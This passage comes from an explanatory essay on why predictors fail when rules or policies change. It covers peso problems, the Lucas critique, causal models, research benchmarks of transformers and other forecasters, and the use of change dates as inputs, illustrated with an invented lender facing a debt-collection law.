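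If savers thought there was a 5% chance each year of a 46% devaluation, they needed about 0.05 × 46 = 2.3 percentage points of extra interest to break even. In every year without a devaluation, that extra interest would look like profit, and savers would seem to have been too pessimistic. An economist with data only from those years would find that their forecasts repeatedly erred in the same direction, and might conclude that savers were irrational.

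Evans's general definition, in *Peso Problems*, is that a peso problem exists when the possibility of a sudden shift in future conditions affects what well-informed people expect. In the model in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (1989), traders use all available information correctly, yet forward exchange rates, which are prices agreed now for a later exchange, produce errors that look predictable. Such a rate can even indicate the wrong direction of change.

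Fear of a change can also distort a model fitted to years in which the change didn't happen. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the CCAPM* examines a standard model that explains asset prices by people's consumption. If investors expect a catastrophe that doesn't occur in the sample, the fitted model gives implausible values for their dislike of risk, because the prices reflect a fear that looks groundless in the data.

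In one case, investors feared a change in official procedure. The Federal Reserve had steered interest rates towards targets, but from 1979 it let them swing widely. Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, used interest rates on deposits of different lengths to estimate how likely investors thought a return to targeting was, and the estimates were plausible. In 1982 the Federal Reserve did replace the 1979 policy, adopting a procedure that reduced the swings.

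The peso problem is also a convenient excuse, since anyone can defend a biased forecast by pointing to a disaster that might have happened. Data from other countries provide some check on this defense. *Peso Problem Explanations for Term Structure Anomalies* tests whether US investors had expected periods of high interest rates to be more common than they turned out to be. Its model, estimated on seven countries, considerably weakened the evidence that US rates contradicted the standard theory. But the US data were still somewhat implausible under the model, so the shortage of high-rate periods explained only part of the anomaly.

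### What a clean backtest is worth

A backtest applies a predictor to past periods as if they were the future. If a rule has a 2% chance of changing each year, and the years are independent, the chance that ten years of data contain no change is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Yearly chance of a change | No change in 5 years | No change in 10 years | No change in 25 years |
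|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 7% |

Ten years without a change is weak evidence that a rule is permanent. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that a rule will never change and that it has a 2% chance of changing each year. After ten years without a change, the probability that the rule can change falls only from 50% to 45%. If the 2% figure is correct, the analyst would need about 150 years of data to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

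Most predictors depend on many rules. If a predictor depends on 20 rules, and each independently has a 2% chance of changing per year, the chance that at least one changes in the coming year is 33%. Ten years of data would contain four changes on average, so a backtest would probably include some rule change, but the chance that it includes a change to any particular rule is only 18%.

Backtests also favour predictors that ignore rare changes. The lender might compare its usual forecast of 2% with one that allows for a 2% chance of the collection law, which gives 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 6% = 2.08%. In a decade without the law, the second forecast would be slightly too high every year and score worse, even though it was the better average over everything that might have happened. Still, the lender would gain little by switching to it, because a shift of 0.08 percentage points changes hardly any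 decisions. The law itself would turn a monthly profit of about $1.57 million into a loss of about $0.70 million, so the lender needs a plan for that month more than a slightly higher average forecast.

### The error floor for forecasts based only on history

In a position paper, Dai and colleagues argue against building one large forecasting model for every kind of time series. They rely partly on what they call the Autoregressive Blindness Bound, which says that in a system subject to outside interventions, a forecaster that uses only the series' own history cannot reduce its average error below a certain level. They don't prove this themselves but take it from Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), *Intervention-Aware Forecasting*. Two of the position paper's four authors also co-wrote that earlier paper, so the position paper isn't independent confirmation of the result.

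The linear version is easy to derive. Suppose the next value of a series is

next = k × now + b × u,

where u is an intervention with mean μ and variance σ², and b is the sensitivity of the series to it. The best forecast from history alone is k × now + b × μ. Its error is b × (u − μ), with an average square of b²σ². Any other forecast from the same history adds a further squared error. However large the model, b²σ² is the minimum.

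The proof by Xu and colleagues assumes that the series shows the complete state of the system and that forecasts are scored by squared error. It also assumes that each period's intervention is drawn afresh from one fixed distribution, independent of the history. This last assumption is a poor fit for many rule changes. A new law usually stays in force, so its effects soon appear in the history and even a simple forecaster can adjust to them. Governments also often act after visible trouble, in which case the history contains some warning.

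The floor is low when the series is insensitive to the intervention, when the intervention hardly varies, or when the history largely predicts the intervention. Dai and colleagues write that the floor is proportional to the intervention's magnitude and variance, but the formula depends only on the variance and the squared sensitivity. Even a huge intervention adds nothing to the floor if it never varies, because the forecaster absorbs its effect into the average.

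For rare changes, the floor can be tiny even when the change would cause a large error. Suppose a measure adds 4 points to the default rate in any month when it applies. If it applies at random in half of all months, the floor is a typical error of 2 points. If it applies in one month out of 600, which matches a 2% yearly chance, the floor is 0.16 points. The forecast still misses by almost 4 points in the month when the measure applies, so a team that judged its exposure by average error would greatly underestimate it.

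Dai and colleagues anticipate the objection that the bound is a tautology, since a model obviously cannot account for something it doesn't observe. They reply that the bound refutes a belief behind universal forecasting models, namely that enough data will teach a model about all possible interventions, including unique shocks. The bound shows that more history cannot replace knowledge of what u will be. But its proof treats interventions as repeated draws from a stable distribution, and a unique shock is not such a draw. The constant-rule argument covers unique shocks more directly.

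Xu and colleagues also prove that knowing one of several independent interventions lowers the floor by that intervention's own b²σ². This assumes that the forecaster knows the sensitivity b. If the intervention varied in the training data, the forecaster can estimate b, and supplying the missing input closes an information gap. If it never varied, the forecaster can't estimate b from that data, and so can't calculate the effect of the change even with perfect notice of it.

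### Drifting coefficients in large models

In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, Coqueret and Laguerre (2026) tested whether a big enough model can cope with a relationship shift by itself, using linear models with more coefficients than observations. Earlier research had found that such models can forecast surprisingly well, but it usually assumed that the true coefficients stay the same. Coqueret and Laguerre let them differ between training and use.

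Let m be the number of coefficients per observation, with m above 1. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and leaving out terms for inputs the model lacks, they show that the expected squared error approaches

σ²/(m − 1) + D/m + (1 − 1/m) × S.

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, D is the squared distance between the old and new coefficients, and S is the squared size of the new ones. The error rises with D, so drift always increases it. Because of the division by m, drift adds less error in larger models, but only because they learned less. With σ², D and S all equal to 1 and 50 coefficients per observation, the error is 1.020. It would be 1.0004 without drift, and a model that used none of the inputs would have an error of 1.

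Coqueret and Laguerre then examined a strategy that holds more of the US stock market when the model forecasts higher returns. In the simplest version of their theory, the strategy's average profit is proportional to the alignment between the old and new coefficients. It makes nothing on average if the two sets are unrelated and loses money if they point in opposite directions. Drift reduced profit relative to risk more for models with more coefficients than observations, and more still when the inputs carried a weak signal, as they usually do in finance.

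With real data, they fitted 600 coefficients to 12 months of returns at a time, using 600 inputs generated from 15 original ones. With one common setting, the average monthly return was 7.24% in 2005–2019 but 0.52% in 1975–1989. An analyst who in 1974 chose the setting that had worked best over the previous 15 years would have hoped for about 5% a month but earned less than 1%. The returns were also extremely risky, with implied volatility above 100% a year.

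To check that coefficients had drifted, Coqueret and Laguerre estimated them over moving 15-year windows and searched for breaks. The strongest break was in December 1982, the same year the Federal Reserve abandoned the policy that Lewis studied. This is weak evidence of a link, because an estimate that covers 15 years can't date a break to a particular month, and the search found many more breaks under a looser setting. Coqueret and Laguerre also simulated returns with coefficients that didn't drift, and the strategy did much better on them. That comparison probably exaggerates how much drift hurt the strategy, since the simulated returns followed the model's own coefficients with no noise added. The results are still a good reason not to assume that size protects against changed relationships.

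### Auditing the training window

A practical way to work out why a predictor would miss a change is for its owner to list every rule behind its data that was in force during the training window, with the dates each rule started, changed or ended. Statutes are easy to list, but internal procedures and changes to forms matter too, and often only the staff who enter the data remember their dates.

The owner then marks each rule that never varied and traces which inputs and outcomes it affects. For the invented lender, with a training window from 2016 to 2025, part of the list might look like this.

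| Rule | In the training window | What it touches | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on debt collection | Never varied | Repayment by people who pay under pressure | Effect gap, with a likely behavioural response |
| Reporting of missed payments | Never varied | The flag, and through it who gets a loan | Effect gap that old files can partly close |
| Cap on interest rates | Changed in May 2019 | Monthly payments and who applies | Information gap if no input records the cap |
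| Half-price debt settlement | Began in June 2025 | Deliberate missed payments | Behavioural response, with only early data |

Tracing the path shows which effect gaps are easier to close. The reporting rule acts on records, so the lender can delete flags from copies of its old files, rerun its lending decisions and count the resulting defaults. It could calculate the 4.29% default rate this way before any such law was passed. But editing old files can't show how borrowers would behave under a different collection law.

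The owner can backtest the predictor across the date of a rule change. For the interest-rate cap, the lender would fit the predictor using only loans whose outcomes it knew by the end of April 2019, then forecast the loans made from May onwards. It should repeat this at several dates when no rule changed, because accuracy usually falls somewhat as a predictor ages. The cap is a plausible cause only if accuracy falls clearly further in May 2019 than at the other dates, and even then something else that month may have caused the drop. If adding an input for the cap restores the accuracy, the problem was an information gap, though some experiments supply only the date of a change, so the model still has to estimate its effect.

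Dai and colleagues propose a measure that suits this test, Time-to-Recovery, which is the number of periods after a change until the forecast error returns to its earlier average. A single lucky month can meet that definition, so a lender would do better to require several good months in a row. The lender should also count up to the date when it knew the outcomes, since a loan made in May may not default until the following year.

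The data include no change in the collection law, so the model can't be tested before and after one. The law stays on the list as an untested dependency, next to the name of the person who will watch for bills that would change it.

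## Deciding whether a causal model would help

Closing an effect gap requires knowledge from outside the training data, and a *causal model* is one way to supply it. The model specifies which quantities affect which others, so its user can compute the effect of changing one. Building it takes expertise, and its assumptions may be wrong, so the owner of a predictor needs to know which rule changes justify the effort.

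In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo compared a fitted economic relationship to the link between a car's throttle and its speed on a flat road. A driver can rely on that link without knowing how engines work, until someone alters the engine. In 1953 another economist, Jacob Marschak, concluded that forecasters don't need to understand a mechanism while it stays the same, but need some knowledge of it to forecast the effect of a policy that changes it.

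### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas made the argument famous in 1976, after a failure of economic policy that Gupta and Imas describe in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*. Historical data seemed to show a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, so governments tried to lower unemployment by allowing higher inflation. In the 1970s, after oil prices jumped, expansionary policy brought high inflation and high unemployment together. Workers who expected inflation had asked for higher wages, and firms had hired fewer of them. The old relationship depended on what people expected, and the policy changed their expectations.

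A small example shows the mechanism. Let m be this year's growth in the money supply and y the gap between output and its normal level, both in percent. Suppose that only unexpected money growth affects output:

y = m − E[m],

where E[m] is the growth people expected. For decades the central bank has set m at 0.9 times last year's value, plus a small random amount. People know this, so E[m] = 0.9 × m(last). An analyst who fits y to m and m(last) will find

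y = m − 0.9 × m(last),

which matches every past year exactly.

The bank now announces that it will set m at 0.2 times last year's value. Money grew by 10% last year and grows by 2% this year. People expected 0.2 × 10 = 2, so they aren't surprised and output stays normal. The fitted rule gives 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7, which wrongly predicts a deep recession.

| Forecaster | Expected money growth used | Forecast of y |
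|---|---|---|
| Rule fitted to past data | 9, built into the coefficient | −7 |
| Causal model, not told of the new policy | 9 | −7 |
| Causal model, told of the new policy | 2 | 0 |
| What happens | 2 | 0 |

The fitted rule had the correct value of m but still failed, because its 0.9 describes what people used to expect. A causal model separates the effect of surprises from the central bank's policy, so its user can replace 0.9 with 0.2 without changing the rest. This closes the effect gap but not the information gap, because a user who hasn't heard of the new policy will keep 0.9 and get the same −7.

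The public also has to hear of the change. If the bank had switched in secret, people would still have expected 9%, and output would have fallen by 7%, as the fitted rule predicted. A forecaster therefore needs to know the bank's new rule and how many people know and believe it.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) generalizes this argument. A model that has learned the mechanism separately from the policy rule can handle a new policy if its user substitutes the new rule. But when people act on the policy they expect in future, the user must also solve the model again to work out their new expectations.

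Lucas recommended building models from households' preferences and firms' aims, because a change of policy should not change those. As Gupta and Imas point out, the forecasts from such a model are only as good as the model. If unexpected money had no effect on output, the example's causal model would be wrong in every year with a surprise, whether or not the policy changed.

### Seeing and doing

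The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation that separates predicting from intervening. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of the outcome among cases where someone *observes* that X equals x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is its distribution when someone *sets* X to x. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the formula that connects them. In a causal model, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. To compute the effect of setting a variable, the user deletes that variable's factor and fixes its value in the remaining factors.

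The invented lender's missed-payment flag makes a convenient case. Suppose the flag marks exactly the 10% of applicants whose finances are poor, and that poor finances cause both the flag and the defaults. Then

P(finances, flag, default) = P(finances) × P(flag | finances) × P(default | finances).

Among applicants without a flag, 2% default. If a law deletes every flag, the middle factor disappears and all applicants are now without a flag, so the default rate in that group rises to 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.

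A different causal model fits the same records equally well. Perhaps the flag itself causes defaults, because other lenders charge flagged people more and they can't afford the extra interest. In that case, deleting every flag would bring the default rate down to 2%. The lender can't tell which model is right from records of flags and defaults alone, and would need other evidence, such as bank statements from before each missed payment.

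Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that a system can't become robust without any such causal knowledge, if robustness means doing well after a large enough range of changes. Their theorem concerns a decision maker that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a score. Suppose it decides almost optimally after every change that remaps a variable's values, such as fixing the variable or shifting it by a set amount, and after every random mixture of these changes. Its decisions then contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score.

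The proof works by gradually altering the mixture of changes and noting where the best decision switches. Those switching points are enough to reconstruct the probabilities and causal links between variables. The reconstruction is exact if the decisions are optimal. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

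The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment. A forecast of rain meets this condition, but an interest rate that makes a loan harder to repay does not. The theorem also requires the best decision to depend on the environment, and it excludes a few finely balanced cases in which a variable matters but never changes the best decision. Changes that introduce a new variable or alter which cases get selected don't fit its framework naturally. Most importantly for rule changes, the theorem gives the decision maker a separate policy for each change, so the decision maker in effect knows which change has occurred.

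The theorem concerns robustness to a very wide range of changes, so it does not imply that every deployed predictor needs a full causal model. A lender preparing for one collection law, for example, needs to know only the effect of that law.

### Using the effects of past policy shocks

For some policy changes, economists can forecast the effect from past data without specifying the whole mechanism. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2021) start from two established approaches. Followers of Lucas use a fully specified model to study a new policy rule that everyone understands. Followers of Christopher Sims can use statistics alone to study departures from policy that people don't recognise as a new rule. McKay and Wolf show that statistics can also answer Lucas's question if policy affects people only through the current and expected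 future path of its instrument, such as an interest rate, regardless of why the instrument follows that path.

They use an economy with two periods, and invented numbers make it concrete. Let x be output and z the interest rate, both measured in points from their normal levels. People can foresee both periods, and a slump is under way:

x₀ = −2 − 0.5 × z₀ + 0.5 × x₁

x₁ = −3 − 0.5 × z₁.

The central bank's existing rule keeps z at zero. Output is then 3.5 points below normal in the first period, when people already anticipate the bad second period, and 3 points below in the second. We want to know what would happen if the bank instead cut the rate by one point for each point of lost output.

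Suppose an economist doesn't know the two equations but has measured the effects of past departures from the rule. A surprise cut of one point raised output by 0.5 in the same period. The announcement of a one-point cut for the next period raised output by 0.5 in that period and by 0.25 straight away. The economist looks for a cut now, c₀, and an announced cut later, c₁, that together make the new rule hold:

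c₁ = 3 − 0.5 × c₁

c₀ = 3.5 − 0.5 × c₀ − 0.25 × c₁.

Both cuts come out at 2 points, and output is 2 points below normal in each period. Solving the original equations under the new rule gives the same answer. People in this economy face the same path of interest rates under the new rule as under the old rule with two announced cuts, so they behave the same way.

If the second cut came as a surprise rather than being announced, output in the first period would instead be 2.33 points below normal. An economist who had evidence only on surprise cuts would therefore slightly underestimate the benefit of a rule that everyone understood.

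The condition fails when people treat a policy decision as a clue to what the authorities know. A rate cut might then alarm firms because they infer that the central bank has seen bad news, and a different rule would change how they interpret the cut. McKay and Wolf also assume that effects are linear, so their method is better suited to policies that smooth booms and slumps than to lasting changes in the normal state of the economy, such as a new inflation target.

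It also requires evidence on changes at every future date, and economists have little of it. *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2026) reviews the best-known estimates of how interest-rate shocks affect the US economy and concludes that nearly all measure the effects of short-lived changes. The paper uses economic models only to estimate the effects of longer-lasting changes.

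They tried this on three questions: whether different policy could have made the post-war economy more stable, how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero, and what the Federal Reserve could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021. For the first two, the answers from past shocks alone were close to those that also used a model. For the third, the answers differed because forecasts showed inflation lasting a long time, so the effects of interest rates far in the future mattered.

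Caravello and colleagues made each model match the same evidence on short-lived changes, but the models still gave different predictions for a promise of higher rates later. In standard models, the promise would have lowered inflation at once with little or no short-run loss of output, and it made little difference whether the model had one typical household or many different ones. In models where the firms that set prices give little weight to the distant future, the promise was ineffective. This is the constant-rule problem on a larger scale, because several models fit every change in the data but give different predictions for a change the data don't include. No later outcome can show which prediction was right, because the Federal Reserve followed only one policy.

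Few rule changes outside central banking come with such a rich record of earlier shocks. An agency that has often raised and lowered a benefit might use the same reasoning, but a lender facing its first collection law has no earlier shocks to measure.

### Tests on simulated economies

In a simulated economy, researchers know the true effect of every policy and can check a predictor against it. Gupta and Imas generated data from a standard New Keynesian model, a small set of equations linking output, inflation and the interest rate. They trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, on the data and tested it on an economy whose parameters were not in the training data.

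The transformer's forecasts over 50 periods followed the true values closely but slightly underestimated the extremes. Tracing the effect of a single shock over time was harder. The transformer usually got the initial direction and rough size of the effect right, but its forecasts oscillated too much and sometimes had the wrong sign in later periods. A central bank that acted on them might have reversed course for no reason. A linear model fitted to past values had a mean squared error about ten times as large.

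After readers objected, Gupta and Imas acknowledged that the comparison favoured the transformer, which had received the economy's parameters and the latest shocks as inputs. Providing those inputs amounted to telling it about the rule change. In their second test, a transformer that saw only the observable series clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's hidden state from noisy data.

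In reply, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, on the blog whymacro, distinguishes neural networks whose designers supply the conditions an economy must satisfy from those with only the information available to an economist who doesn't know the true model. The second experiment comes closer to the economist's position. But the original training data came from many simulated economies with different parameters, so the transformer had many examples of how different rules work. A country's own records usually cover only a few policy regimes, and sometimes just one.

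Xu tested five predictors trained on data from a single regime. His benchmark uses dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive an economy's path from the choices of households, firms and governments. The predictors learned to forecast an economy's next state from its current state and the coming shocks. With ordinary shocks and unchanged policy, their errors ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08, scaled by each variable's normal variation. Xu then applied shocks five times the normal size or changed a policy rule.

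He also trained the same predictors on wider data that the economic model had generated under larger shocks and other policies. The number of cases stayed the same. These are the errors in the simplest economy, where the new policy raised average government spending by a quarter and made its swings last longer.

| Predictor | Large shocks, narrow training | Large shocks, wide training | New policy, narrow training | New policy, wide training |
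|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Simple neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a network with memory) | 3.44 | 1.40 | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| NextLat (a modified transformer) | 3.31 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 0.28 |

With narrow training, the more flexible predictors made much larger errors outside familiar conditions. Wide training cut every error under the new policy by a factor of at least eight. However, as Xu says, the wide data covered the range of policies he used in the test. The result therefore shows that examples of a policy help, but not that a predictor can extrapolate to a policy unlike any in its data.

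The predictors' errors under a new policy depended on how far it moved the economy from its usual state. In one simulation, the central bank began to respond more strongly to inflation, which kept the economy near that state, and errors after narrow training were only about 0.2. In another, a cheaper licence to start a business raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units. All five predictors failed, with errors between 12.9 and 18.9, and wide training reduced these to between 0.03 and 0.72. An owner can get a rough idea of the risk by checking whether a new rule would push inputs outside the range in the training data.

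An approximate causal model can also predict poorly. Xu replaced the curved relationships in the true model of the simplest economy with straight lines, a common simplification. Under large shocks, this version had an error of about 0.80, roughly twice that of the simple neural network. Wide training also made some predictors less accurate in ordinary conditions, and in the economy with new firms it raised NextLat's error under large shocks from 3.2 to 10.6.

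The benchmark is a preprint by a single author, who tuned the predictors only lightly. He did not compare the wide data with equally varied data from a source without economic theory, so the gains may come from variety alone. More fundamentally, the same economic model generated both the training data and the correct answers. A real economy may behave differently from any DSGE model, in which case a predictor trained on simulated policies would make confident but wrong predictions about real ones.

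*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025), a paper with the same title as the blog post, applies this approach to real data. It mixes millions of simulated histories from a DSGE model with actual macroeconomic records, trains a transformer on the mixture and forecasts through 2025. Forecasting actual data is a better check than forecasting simulated data, but it can test the simulated policies only where something similar later happened.

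### A predictive model in the crash of 2020

A purely predictive model accurately predicted trading during the market crash of early 2020, according to *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Clayton and Coppola built the model to forecast which assets investment funds and other non-bank investors will buy and sell. It treats investors and assets as a network, linked by who holds what, and was trained on 14 years of data ending in 2019.

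*The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (Clayton and Coppola, 2026) applies the model to investors with nearly $40 trillion in assets. They report that during periods of stress, it explained more than ten times as much of the difference in returns between assets as traditional approaches did. That ratio depends heavily on how little the traditional approaches explained. Going from 1% to 10% would be a tenfold improvement but would leave most of the variation unexplained.

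The pandemic was a qualitative shock for the economy as a whole, but the link between what a fund holds and what it sells under pressure may have changed much less. A fund whose clients want their money back has to sell something it owns, whatever their reason for leaving. If that explains the result, the pandemic was mostly an input shift for the model, and the model's success is little evidence that it could predict sales under a new rule about what funds may sell.

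If a regulator acts on such a model, Coppola told SIEPR, investors may buy vulnerable assets because they expect the model to prompt a rescue, or move their risks to places the regulator can't see. In *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) include this reaction in a mathematical model of a regulator that must choose between accurate forecasts and knowledge of what an intervention does. They find that even a purely predictive model can improve the regulator's decisions by showing where to intervene. Forecasts and causal knowledge also increase each other's value, because a regulator gains more from knowing which fund is about to sell if it also knows what would stop the sale.

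### Do causal inputs make a predictor more robust?

Some researchers have proposed a less demanding way to use causal knowledge, which is to keep an ordinary predictor but give it only inputs that cause the outcome. This assumes, as Haavelmo did, that a causal mechanism stays the same when other things change. For example, another hospital might record symptoms differently, but smoking should damage lungs there too.

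Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to sort the inputs. When predicting diabetes, for instance, they classified education and past smoking as causes, obesity as arguably a cause, and high blood pressure as a consequence. They trained predictors on some groups of people and tested them on others.

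In every task, models that used all the inputs were more accurate than models that used only causal inputs, both on the groups in the training data and on new groups. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal-input models when they were applied to a new group. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal inputs improved accuracy on new groups. Specialised causal learning methods did no better than standard ones.

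Part of the explanation is how much information the causal predictors left out. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 inputs as clearly causal. In theory, a predictor based on true causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when the other inputs may change without limit, but the groups in these tests were far from that worst case. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, predictors using causal inputs did better only after a strong shift. They argue that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods succeed.

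Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the tests did not meet the theory's conditions. They re-examined three tasks with especially large gaps between the two types of predictor. Many inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most, while the relationship hardly changed for many non-causal inputs. Either the labels were wrong or some unrecorded factor affected both the input and the outcome.

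The reply explains the result, but the result still matters in practice. Nastl and Hardt chose their labels carefully from published research, and a lender or hospital would have to do the same. A method that depends on inputs with stable relationships is hard to use if experts can't reliably pick those inputs.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where causal inputs do win. The outcome depends on a causal input x and on other inputs r, with s controlling the relationship between r and the outcome:

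y = a × x + s × b × r + noise.

The predictors were trained with s = 1. In the test, the predictor with all inputs was more accurate when s stayed at 1, but the causal predictor was more accurate when s became −1, which reversed the relationship.

When a single non-causal input r is uncorrelated with x, dropping it reduces the error only if the rule change removes more than half of r's relationship with the outcome, or reverses it. Excluding noise, the average squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the predictor with all inputs and to s² for the causal predictor. At s = 0.8 these factors are 0.04 and 0.64, and they are equal at s = 0.5.

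The groups in Nastl and Hardt's tests differed in characteristics such as race, and these differences may be milder than the effect of a new law. Their study is strong evidence against dropping non-causal inputs as a routine precaution. It is weaker evidence when a law targets one particular input and the owner has a specific reason to expect that input to stop predicting the outcome.

An owner who has a few outcomes from after the change doesn't have to decide in advance whether a causal model would help. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose between several candidate predictors in that situation. Its example is a skin cancer predictor applied to a population with a different skin tone. One symptom will look different there, and another may or may not. A cautious team would use only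 the causes of the disease, but a predictor that includes the second symptom will be more accurate if that symptom is unaffected.

For linear predictors, a few new outcomes are provably enough to pick the better candidate if the candidates differ clearly in accuracy. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between their errors, provided the old data are plentiful and the inputs haven't shifted too far. If the gap is too small for the available sample, no method can reliably pick the better candidate. Large changes in the mechanism tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the change is severe.

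The lender could use this after the collection law takes effect. Suppose one candidate model predicts that 2% of unflagged borrowers will default, and another, fitted in a state that already has the law, predicts 6%. For 300 loans to unflagged borrowers, the first predicts 6 defaults and the second 18, a difference that is easy to see. But the lender would have to wait until those loans had run long enough to default.

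### Choosing for a particular rule

The lender needs little causal knowledge to predict the effect of the interest-rate cap, because the cap has already varied. For the reporting law, the lender only has to assume that deleting a flag doesn't change a borrower's finances. The debt settlement scheme is closer to Lucas's example, because its effect depends on what borrowers learn and expect.

Predicting the effect of the collection law requires a causal model, but a very small one is enough. Suppose 630 unflagged borrowers fall behind each month and the lender calls all of them. After the calls, 450 pay and 180 default, which is the usual default rate of 2% on 9,000 loans. The new law would ban the calls. If half of the 450 would pay without a call, defaults rise to 405, or 4.5%. If none would, defaults rise to 630, or 7%. The lender breaks even at 4.76%, so it would lose money across most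 of this range. It can work this out without modeling household finances or the wider economy.

An experiment could narrow the range before the law passes. The lender could pick 50 of the 630 late borrowers at random and not call them. If the calls work as the earlier figures imply, about 43 of the 50 would default instead of 14, at an extra cost of roughly $180,000. Allowing for chance, that result would put the default rate under the law between about 5.3% and 6.7%, entirely above the break-even rate. Because the lender itself decides who gets a call, the trial would measure the effect of the calls rather than just their correlation with defaults.

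However, the 50 borrowers would not know that the calls had stopped, whereas the law would be public. Some people who now pay on time because they fear the calls would have less reason to do so, and the trial includes none of them. Like the surprise cut in McKay and Wolf's economy, the trial leaves out people's response to an announcement, which the forecast for an announced rule has to add. The trial's estimate is therefore likely to be too low once borrowers learn what the law allows.

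## Telling the predictor about the change

Most laws and official policies become public before they take effect, so the owner of a predictor can supply a coming change as an input. The lender's trial might show that the collection law will push defaults above 5%, but the predictor will still output 2% on the law's first day unless something in its inputs marks that day. A date takes the least effort to supply. A written description takes more effort, because the predictor has to process text. A language model that searches for news takes the most effort, mainly because someone has to check what it finds.

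### A date as an input

The lender can add a column that holds 0 for loans made before the law and 1 for loans made after it. At first this doesn't change the forecasts, because every past loan has a 0, but it helps once the first outcomes under the new law arrive. Suppose the lender has 24 months of loans with a default rate of 2% and one month with 6%. A predictor that averages all 25 months forecasts 2.16%, while one that uses the column to set aside the old months forecasts 6%. The new month contains 9,000 loans, so chance is unlikely to move that estimate by more than half a percentage point.

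Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, used simulated sequences to measure how much knowing the date of a change helps a transformer. Each sequence had 30 input-outcome pairs. One linear relationship produced the pairs before the change, and an unrelated one produced the rest. The change came anywhere from the 10th to the 20th pair in training, and always at the 12th in the test. Each transformer had one of four levels of information about the date.

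| Information about the date | Error just after the change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date, in advance | About the same as with no data at all | Improves with each new pair |
| Exact date, one step late | Almost ten times as large | Catches up at the next step |
| Only the range of possible dates | Almost ten times as large | Takes several more pairs |
| None | Almost ten times as large | Takes several more pairs |

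The last two rows match because the range of dates never varied in training, so the transformers without any information learned it anyway.

Even the transformer that was given the exact date in advance had no information about the new relationship. The date stopped it from applying the old relationship, so its forecasts just after the change were uninformed rather than badly wrong. They became good only as new pairs arrived.

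The date also improved forecasts before the change, because a forecaster without it has to hedge. The best forecast is then a weighted average,

forecast = α₁ × m₁ + α₂ × m₂ + …,

where m₁ is the forecast that would be right if the change came at the first candidate date, and α₁ is the probability of that date given the data so far. If the lender knew both default rates but gave only a 30% chance that the law had begun to bite, it would forecast 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2% = 3.2%. That is too high if the law has had no effect yet and too low if it has.

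Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate this average. It can keep running totals of the data and subtract the total up to each candidate date, which leaves only the data since then. Each candidate date needs its own attention head, the component that pulls information from earlier positions. If the date of the change is known, there is only one candidate, so one head is enough.

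In one variant, the new relationship was nearly the exact reverse of the old one. The transformer given the date used the old data to forecast the new relationship, because it had been trained on many such reversals. A date can therefore help a predictor more if it has examples of the effects of similar changes.

The researchers also tested whether knowing the date helps with real policy changes, using Thai infectious disease records from 1980 to 2021. They cut the records into episodes of 30 observations, each with one policy change. For each episode, a pretrained forecasting model, TabPFN-TS, received the other episodes as examples and forecast the next three observations. Every version of the model had a flag for whether the policy would push the series up or down, and some versions also had the distance to the date of the change. When forecasts were made shortly before the change and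 extended past it, the best version with the date had an error about 25% lower than without it. All versions had the flag, so this difference reflects the date alone. The advantage faded as the model received observations from after the change.

That figure is generous for a lender facing its first collection law, because the model had dozens of observations from around other policy changes and the lender has none. The test also used some examples from years after the episode being forecast, which nobody could have had at the time.

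A second real test used announcements by the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Adding the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement as an input lowered the error of next-day forecasts for both the federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index. These announcements come about eight times a year, so a three-year training window contains many of them. Anyone who copies the method should take the dates from the calendar published in advance, because a historical list also includes emergency meetings. A countdown to a meeting that nobody expected would give the model information that was not available at the time.

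### A description in words

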